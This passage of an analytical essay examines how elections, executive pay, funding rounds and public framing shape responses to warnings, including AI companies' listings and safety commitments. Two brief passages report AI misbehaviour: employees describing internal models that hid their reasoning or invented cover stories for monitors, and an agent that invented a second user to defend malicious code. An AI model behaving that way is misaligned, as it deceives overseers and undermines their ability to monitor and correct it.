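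Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects earned no more votes, which counts against this explanation because larger projects should be easier to notice. But a project's size is a poor measure of its publicity. One federal programme, Project Impact, did involve communities openly. In the late 1990s it gave 57 of them grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

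A second explanation is that a few people care strongly about relief. If 2% of a county's voters received a relief cheque and 40% of them switched to the president's party as a result, the party would gain 0.8 points. That is about the gain Healy and Malhotra found when relief rose tenfold. Such a small group would barely affect the results of a national survey, even if everyone else preferred prevention.

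The governor experiment also simplified the choice. Respondents knew only whether they had voted for the governor last time and what the governor had done about disasters. Voters also judge a real president on the economy and perhaps a war, and most of them favor a party. Under those conditions, a sincere preference for prevention could be too weak to change a vote.

A field experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Before a real election, researchers could tell a random half of voters what the incumbent had spent on prevention, then compare how the two halves voted. If the informed half voted for the incumbent more often, officials could gain votes by advertising their spending on prevention. If not, the preferences in the surveys are probably too weak to matter much in an election. None of the studies described here includes such an experiment.

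Both sides cite the same Californian vote. In January 2005 the state's water department warned in a paper of severe flooding in the Central Valley, which experts called a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina struck that August. In November 2006, 64% of voters approved Proposition 1E, which let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly.

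Gilens and colleagues take the result as evidence that stated preferences carry over into votes, because a poll two weeks earlier had put support at about 60%. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters needed a disaster first, and the official argument for the measure did appeal to the lesson of Katrina. The two readings are compatible, because voters may favour prevention all along while legislators put it on the ballot only once a disaster has made that look safe.

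That mood may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The second question was narrower, which exaggerates the fall, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain a drop this large.

### Governors who cannot run again

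Term limits offer a way to test whether officials take a longer view when they will never face voters again. Many US states bar governors from running again after two terms. A governor serving a final term under these limits is a lame duck, an office-holder who cannot or will not serve again.

List and Sturm, in *How Elections Matter* (2006), used governors' term limits to study environmental spending in 48 states from 1970 to 2000. They proposed that most voters pay little attention to a minor issue such as the environment, but a few will vote on it alone. A governor who wants another term therefore has reason to please whichever side has more of these single-issue voters, even if the governor disagrees with them. Once governors cannot run again, they no longer have that reason and do what they prefer.

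The study measured environmental policy by what states spent on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources. This came to about $27 per person a year in 1982–84 dollars, or 1.8% of general state spending. The study classed the eight states with the highest membership rates in three big environmental organisations as "green" and the rest as "brown".

On average, lame-duck governors spent about 3% more on the environment than governors who could run again, but the direction differed between brown and green states. When governors could no longer run, spending rose in brown states and fell by about 6% in green states. Where the last election had been close, it rose by about 9% in brown states and fell by about 20% in green states. Governors who had won by a landslide, with roughly 65 to 70% of the vote, spent about the same whether or not they could run again.

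The evidence for the fall in green states is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Four of the eight green states had no effective limit on governors' terms in this period, so the result depends on a few governors of California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon. California and Colorado adopted limits only in 1990. When List and Sturm also counted Delaware and New Jersey as green, the estimated difference between green and brown states halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated rise in brown states was more robust.

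Term limits can also change what companies do. Doyle, Di Maria and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior*, examined what American power plants spent on controlling water pollution between 1985 and 2005. They compared states where a Democrat had narrowly won the governorship with states where a Republican had, since the winner of a very close election is almost a matter of chance. The winner's party made no difference when the governor could run again, but plants spent less under term-limited Democrats than under term-limited Republicans. States with term-limited Democrats also carried out fewer pollution inspections, and lower spending went with more chlorine in the water.

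Knowing that an official no longer faces voters is not enough to predict what they will do. In *Legislative Institutions as a Source of Party Leaders' Influence*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge found that state legislators' own views influenced them more than their constituents or their party did. Legislators in states without term limits gave more weight to what party leaders wanted. So term limits may also weaken party leaders' influence, which helps a warning only if the legislator already takes the danger seriously.

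An official who cannot run again still leaves office on a fixed date, and can have a shorter horizon than one who might be re-elected. In the worked example, an official who counted only four years of losses did not fund the measure against a 2% yearly danger, and a governor in a final term is in the same position. A first-term governor might serve eight years. If that governor counts losses in a possible second term, the measure becomes worthwhile once the chance of re-election exceeds about 31%.

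Elections therefore make officials care about voters' reactions, which may work against prevention, but they also give officials a reason to care about what happens after the present term. A lame duck might still look further ahead to protect a reputation in history or to help a successor from the same party, but a term limit does not create those motives.

Gilens and colleagues describe two more recent studies of local officials. In a 2023 study of elected officials in Canada, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas found that those who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. In a 2022 experiment, Mullin and Hansen told randomly chosen officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase. Correcting officials' beliefs about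 what voters want or what the press will notice may therefore make them more receptive to a warning, even if the election calendar stays the same.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence on AI resembles the surveys much more than the election returns. Pollsters can ask whether people worry about AI or favour regulating it, but Americans have elected only one president and two Congresses since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Healy and Malhotra had data from five presidential elections and thousands of counties that received different amounts of money. A federal rule on testing AI models would protect every county at once, leaving no unprotected counties for comparison.

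Polls showing that most people want AI regulated are therefore weak evidence of whether an official will gain or lose votes by regulating it. A poll that asked whether respondents would abandon their usual party over AI would be better evidence. But it would still prompt respondents to think about AI, just as the people rating imaginary governors were prompted to think about disasters.

Healy and Malhotra found that relief cheques won votes but preparedness spending did not. If many people lose their jobs to AI, payments to them would resemble the relief, and money for safety testing would resemble the preparedness spending. This suggests that an official who wanted votes might sincerely accept a warning about job losses and still put the money into compensation.

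The research on governors is more encouraging for people who warn about AI. In 1998 environmental groups gave less than $27,000 to candidates for governor in List and Sturm's eight green states, while electric utilities and oil and gas companies gave more than $1.9 million. List and Sturm argue that money alone cannot explain why governors courted green voters. A small group that votes on AI alone might influence an official in a close race, even against a much richer industry. But people whose jobs or savings depend on AI companies could form such a group too, and most state legislators do not face close races.

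Officials who do fund prevention should probably say so. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, told Georgia Tech that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Support from both parties may be hard to win for AI measures, and the losses they would avoid are harder to explain when voters can't picture a precedent.

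Public opinion also has less influence on a second-term president, whom the US Constitution bars from being elected again. If List and Sturm are right about governors, the current president's own view of AI will matter more than any poll until January 2029. Members of the House elected in November 2026 will have more reason to heed public opinion, because most will want to win again in 2028.

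## Executives and investors: studies of firms and the record of AI companies

Chief executives do not face voters, but shareholders can sell on any trading day, and a board can dismiss an executive without waiting for an election. Stein's model of managers who skimp on hidden investments is theoretical, so it cannot show how often managers do this. Researchers have since asked executives whether they behave this way and looked for signs of it in the accounts of many companies. How often they do so matters for AI because responding to warnings with short lead times depends heavily on people who can act without new legislation.

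### What executives admit

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Most said they would not start a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to reach an earnings target. 78% admitted to giving up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth.

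The executives preferred these cuts to accounting adjustments that the rules would have allowed. They answered in late 2003, two years after the collapse of the energy company Enron, when any accounting adjustment could look like fraud, so the preference may have been stronger then than it is now. The 78% figure also doesn't measure how much value the executives gave up, so those who sacrificed a tiny amount are counted the same as those who were ruining their companies.

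### Pay, tenure and stock-market listings

Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they cannot sell until the award vests on a set date. An executive with a large award vesting this quarter has a strong reason to want a high share price now. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used the size of vesting awards to measure how much each chief executive cared about the current price. Boards usually fix vesting dates years in advance, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain both the vesting and a fall in investment.

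When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, yearly investment growth was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $20 million a year for a company with $10 billion in assets. This noticeable but modest difference equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies gave investors more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts, which would have helped an executive who was about to sell.

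An executive who cuts investment may be dropping a bad project, and the cut is short-sighted only if it reduces long-term value. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, calls this problem one of the two main difficulties in the field. The study therefore examined share buybacks and takeovers, where later returns show whether a decision paid off. Companies that bought shares or other firms while their chief executives had a lot of equity vesting earned worse returns over the following years.

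Ladika and Sautner (2020) studied how chief executives behaved when their stock options vested early. A new American rule was about to make companies record the cost of employee stock options as an expense, and hundreds of companies avoided part of that expense by letting existing options vest at once. The rule took effect at different times depending on when each company's financial year ended, which was close to random. Chief executives who could sell earlier cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and sold more of their shares. The boards had meant to improve the accounts, but they unintentionally shortened their executives' horizons.

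Similarly, Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives of American companies in research-intensive industries spent less on research in their final years. Those who owned more of the company's stock cut less. There was no matching fall in spending that the accounts record as an asset, such as new buildings, which fits Stein's distinction between investments that outsiders can see and those they can't. The finding is old, and an outsider who wants to time a warning rarely knows which year will be an executive's last.

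A stock-market listing exposes a company to all of these pressures at once. Companies that list differ from companies that stay private, so comparing the two directly would mislead. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) instead compared American companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq fell in the weeks after they filed, which had little to do with the quality of their research.

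Bernstein found that the companies that listed kept producing patents, but other inventors cited those patents much less. Some of the best inventors left, and those who remained did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from other firms, so listing changed how they innovated. An AI company that listed could likewise buy outside testing, but the people who understood the risks of its own models would be harder to replace if they left.

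### The case that short-termism is overstated

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism is a large problem. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he noted that critics had been accusing American companies of it since around 1980. If they had been right, decades of neglecting the future should have hurt profits, yet profits were close to record highs. Venture capitalists should also have earned exceptional returns by funding the good projects that listed companies neglected, but they had not.

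Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, makes a related argument about shareholder pressure. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed about 2,000 cases between 1994 and 2007 in which activist hedge funds bought into a company and demanded changes. The companies did no worse over the next five years, which suggests that the funds had not raised share prices at the expense of later performance. Bebchuk concludes that protecting boards from shareholders does not improve companies' long-term value, because it also protects bad managers.

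These findings and the vesting studies can both be right. A cut worth 0.2% of assets in the quarters when an executive has a lot to sell would barely show in the profits of a whole economy. But Kaplan's argument does weigh against the idea that 78% of executives are doing serious damage.

But Kaplan and Bebchuk measure value to shareholders, and much of the harm in AI warnings would fall on other people. In the worked example, at a 5% yearly danger, a company that bore only a tenth of the loss would gain 6.4 over twenty years from a measure that costs 10, so it would lose by adopting the measure however patient its investors were. A longer horizon makes a company careful about harms to itself, but it also needs liability, regulation or an owner who cares before it will be as careful about harms to others.

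### What a funding round does to a horizon

A young company without profits usually sells shares in stages, and investors want evidence of progress before each new round. That evidence might be a number of users, a level of revenue or, for an AI company, a model that beats the last one. Staging protects investors because they can stop funding a company that disappoints. Paul Gompers (1995) found that American venture investors left shorter gaps between rounds when companies had few physical assets and did a lot of research, because such companies are hard to judge from outside. Most AI start-ups also have few physical assets and do a lot of research.

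A founder who faces the 5% yearly danger and counts only the 18 months until the next funding round would value the measure that costs 10 at 7.4, and so would not fund it. An investor whose fund has ten years to run would value it at 40.1 if the investor bore the same loss. The investor can therefore have the longer horizon, and might do more good by agreeing to count safety work as a milestone than by urging the founder to think ahead. A fund in its eighth year has two years left and would narrowly decline the measure, like the two-year official.

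Jean-Noël Barrot (2017) found that companies built up more patents when the funds backing them had more of their life left, which is evidence that a fund's horizon affects the companies it backs. The result may also reflect selection, since fund managers with more time left may choose more inventive companies. Patents are also a poor measure of safety work, since a patent's benefits go to its owner.

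The largest AI companies have raised money on a scale that these studies did not cover. *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026) describes a $65 billion round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion, just before it submitted a draft application to list its shares on 1 June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, some analysts saw Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to list, and argued that being first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two such large listings at once. If executives at either company believed this, a delay of a few months in 2026 would have looked far more damaging to them than the same delay a year later.

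### Safety commitments beside the commercial calendar

Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, have published commitments that are triggered by how dangerous their models become. The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can rewrite them. If commercial pressure shortens their decision horizons, the revisions might cluster around funding rounds and launches.

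| Date | Change to safety commitments | Commercial event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its first policy (19th) | Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion (25th) |
| October 2024 | Anthropic published a second version (15th) | Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22nd) |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revised its framework and added a clause on rivals' releases (15th) | OpenAI announced a $40 billion round (31 March) and launched its o3 model (16th) |
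| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop (14th) | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 (22nd) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its policy and set new roadmap goals (dated the 19th) | Anthropic announced a $30 billion round (12th) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic reported meeting one of those goals early (19th) | Anthropic filed publicly to list its shares (26th) |
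| November 2026 | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model (30th) | Anthropic's shares began trading (19th) |

Every change in the table came within about two weeks of a commercial event, but that timing is only weak evidence that the events caused the changes. If a company had ten newsworthy launches or deals a year, scattered at random, a randomly chosen date would fall within two weeks of at least one of them 54% of the time. With fifteen events a year, the figure would be 68%. The timing could also have an innocent explanation, since these policies set conditions for releasing models and a company about to release one has reason to update its policy.

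Anthropic also met one of its February 2026 goals early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic published this news a week before filing to list, so a company preparing to sell shares may have reasons to hurry good news as well as to drop awkward promises.

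The content of two revisions is more informative than their timing. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. The clause is written evidence that a rival's conduct can weaken OpenAI's safeguards, so this does not have to be inferred from dates.

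Anthropic's February 2026 revision also concerned rivals. In 2023 the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise to stop alone, arguing that one company's pause would help nobody while others went ahead. Commercial self-interest could explain the change, but in models of racing laboratories, a sincere company would also refuse to stop first. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what the company's leaders discussed before the decision and whether they would have kept the promise if rivals had made the same one.

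### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's public filing gave outsiders a much better view of the pressures on a frontier AI company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the version of 2 November 2026. Revenue in the three months to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Costs rose faster than revenue, turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

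Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under long contracts. It also cited $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. Excluding share-based pay and those charges, the business had a profit margin of 15%. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of daily operations.

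The company had also committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of this, almost a quarter, is subject to conditions or termination rights, and some payments run to 2045. A slightly later filing put the total at $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $81 billion at October's pace.

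Contracts that run to 2045 give a company a stake in the distant future, but they may also shorten its executives' horizons. To meet the payments, Anthropic must keep increasing its revenue or raise more money, and in Stein's model the need to sell new shares is one reason managers care about today's share price. Heeding a warning to sell less in 2027 would therefore make it harder to pay bills the company has already agreed to. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

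*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down the danger and mentioned extinction only briefly. As he reads it, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

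Lawyers write a risk section partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and investors are used to long lists of unlikely misfortunes. The warning only partly meets the definition used here, because it names a harm but gives no date and asks for no action. Investors bought the shares anyway. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, although the main American share indexes had hit seven-month lows.

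### What the staff fear

Some employees, who are closer to the evidence than investors, are less confident. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

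Staff who knew the implications of releasing these models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Employees at several frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is direct testimony about executives' horizons, but the sources are anonymous, the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their fear is also a prediction, and the article gives no example of an executive overruling a safety objection to meet a target.

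The disagreement may come less from differences in patience than from differences in belief. An executive who thinks a danger is fixable and an engineer who thinks it is not could look equally far ahead and still reach opposite conclusions. Many employees also hold shares, which gives them some of the same financial interests as executives. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It pointed to a delay in the initial training of a recent model.

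### Choices that cost money

Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave details of such a delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the main passage. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced the decision and that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

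As a rough estimate, a six-week delay would leave Anthropic's revenue about 16% lower than it would have been, or some $3 billion a quarter at October's pace. This assumes that all of the company's growth came from new models and that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 47% a quarter. The real cost is probably smaller, because Anthropic also wins new customers with old models. Even a third of $3 billion would exceed the operating loss for the third quarter.

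Journalists described the decision differently. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training postpones a company's next product but lets it spend the time on other work, whereas withholding a finished model means giving up sales after paying for the training.

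Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

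Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait Anthropic adopted on its own would provide about a tenth of a year. The estimate depends on all the forecasting model's assumptions, but its ordering of the measures is plausible. Anthropic voluntarily accepted the less burdensome part and asked for a law to impose the rest, as Gan's model of racing laboratories would predict.

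Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, whereas a simple account of short-termism would suggest a fall. This may mean that investors do not punish caution when they can see it and know the reason, which fits Stein's view that the problem is hidden investments. But the shares were already volatile. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that they had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before and reached $98.85 on the news. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend, and the company had mentioned a training delay to Axios days earlier, so one morning's trading is not enough to isolate the effect of the announcement.

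Amodei says he accepts such costs because they bring commercial benefits sooner than people expect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Rivals then take an interest in that practice. If this works as described, safety work helps hiring within a month, well within any executive's horizon, and a warning need not rely on anyone's patience. The evidence is the account of a chief executive who benefits if people believe it. Several prominent safety researchers have left the company in recent months, and one former employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety and spoke at a protest outside its offices. These departures suggest that the same hiring pressure can also work against Anthropic.

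Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), helps explain the timing of the delay. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. The essay estimated that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet was 6 to 12 months away, well within the horizon of any sitting chief executive. The delay came eleven weeks after the essay, but Anthropic was also facing protests, departures and its first weeks as a listed company, and any of these might have contributed.

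Anthropic's legal structure is meant to make such choices easier. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less for that reason. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also helps govern the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders can control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only when enough founders have left.

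Founder control removes the fear of a hostile takeover, one of the pressures in Stein's model. Bebchuk objects that it also removes a check on leaders who make mistakes. For people giving warnings, founder control makes a few people's beliefs matter more than market sentiment. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

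Calls for regulation are harder to count as sacrifices. Amodei has proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. A rule that binds every company disadvantages each of them much less than acting alone would, and a company may also prefer a mild federal law to strict state ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company gives stronger evidence of a long horizon when it accepts a burden before its rivals have to. For example, Amodei did not wait for a law before committing to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have access much like that of employees.

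A harder test for Anthropic comes in January 2027, when it must decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin training. It has said it may extend the delay if they have not. Its shareholders will probably be waiting for its first full-year results as a listed company at about that time. If its executives and staff are under the customary 180-day ban on selling shares after a listing, the ban will end in May. The vesting studies suggest that executives are most tempted to cut unseen spending when a large share sale is near.

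## Experiments on how timing and framing move the public

People who warn about AI can choose which date to put on a warning and how to describe the harm, though they can't change when an official's term ends. Campaigners often hear that they should make a distant danger feel close. Psychologists use the term *psychological distance* for how remote a risk feels in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself. If this distance holds people back, a nearer date should make them more worried and readier to support a policy.

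### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested how the timing of AI forecasts affects public opinion in a survey of 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group read no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the survey ran in March 2024, and the forecasts covered work from software engineering to teaching and nursing. Respondents then said when they expected AI to automate their own job and other people's, how much they worried about losing work, and whether they supported measures such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

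Nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more willing to back any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that the forecasts had raised concern about unemployment somewhat but had not changed support for the policies.

Only the 2060 forecast on its own raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That would be awkward for people who expect AI to transform work within a few years, but the evidence for it is weak, because a statistically significant effect may be barely larger than one that isn't significant. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference between two dates of roughly 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers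 spread) four times out of five. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large advantage for near dates, but it could have missed a small one.

Zhang's *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments in which warnings about workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers or reduce opposition to globalisation.

Both AI and the public mood have changed since March 2024. In the evaluation Christiano described, an agent invented a second user to defend its malicious code, which would have sounded like fiction to most of Menon and Zhang's respondents. By early 2026, 41% of employed Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys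 and finds this pattern in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Repeating the experiment now could show a larger or smaller effect. People probably find a forecast of 2030 easier to believe than they did, but those who are already worried have less room to become more worried.

### Writing oneself into the risk

Readers can't tell from a date alone how an event would affect them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built at the University of Michigan to address this gap. It helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. The system asks about the writer's circumstances, proposes how the event might begin for them, and offers a few more words whenever they pause. The writer can accept or ignore each suggestion.

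In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, one group spent about six minutes using a system to write about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, which the system attributed to cuts to the grants that train specialists. Another group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer an immunotherapy had cured. A control group used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 other people, used the same design with a scenario in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted card payments and navigation.

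Everyone then answered questions about policy and about how close the risk felt, such as how clearly they could imagine its effects on themselves. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. The last row is the difference between two published figures, so it is approximate.

| Comparison | Closeness, science funding | Policy attitudes, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Policy attitudes, satellites |
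|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-writing against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Co-writing against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert's story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. The experts' stories made the risks feel about half a standard deviation closer but barely changed policy attitudes.

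Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that many people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and ideology predicted people's views on it better than their views on satellite security. Co-writing did improve attitudes to science funding among people who said they knew little about it, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Among everyone else, the effect was close to zero.

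The researchers also changed their policy questions between the experiments. They asked only two about science funding, one of which was about how much respondents had benefited from American science and had little to do with policy. They asked seven about satellites, including whether respondents would vote against a candidate who cut the spending. They checked several other explanations for the gap and found little support for them, but they did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so their own explanation remains a reasonable guess.

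If the guess is right, vivid stories about AI will probably sway policy attitudes less as opinions harden. Opinions may already be hardening along party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a September 2026 poll that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

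Participants' complaints also show what can go wrong with a vivid warning. The 14-month wait was among the details that people most often praised and most often refused to believe. Some participants who wrote about satellites found the whole scenario too apocalyptic. In the science-funding experiment, about 13% of the complaints concerned people becoming absorbed in their own imagined predicament and losing sight of funding as a public question.

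### Warnings about jobs, extinction and present harms

Politicians usually attach a programme to a warning. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested such messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read a statement by an invented politician, except for a control group that read none. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted growth and promised to promote automation and AI. A balanced version combined the two.

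In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points, persuading nearly one in five of the people who would otherwise have said no. But this general demand did not lead to clear support for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, so the bad news cannot have been the main reason.

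The researchers also asked people to sign a petition. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% of the sample went on to sign it on Change.org, perhaps partly because the survey gave people the link only at the end. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI discourages people from mobilising. That conclusion is too broad for warnings, because the pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

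When the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, it found no remaining effect on policy preferences. In the meantime, Americans had elected Donald Trump and the German government had fallen, which may have made participants forget a short text about robots. But real warnings also compete with major political news.

Some critics think that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain during 2024. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines, about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability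 to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms slightly lower, but this result did not recur in the largest experiment, which had 4,800 people.

This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about two things at once, but it isn't evidence about legislatures or newspapers, which have limited time and space. A bill on extinction risk might still displace a bill on bias.

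Hoes and Gilardi's respondents also thought present harms much more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk the least. The authors, who come from advocacy groups, recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for AI policy in general.

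That strategy assumes that concern about one AI harm leads people to support measures against another. Battiston and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because their pessimistic statement made people want intervention without giving them a clear idea of what kind. A campaign about jobs might win funding for retraining but not for testing dangerous models.

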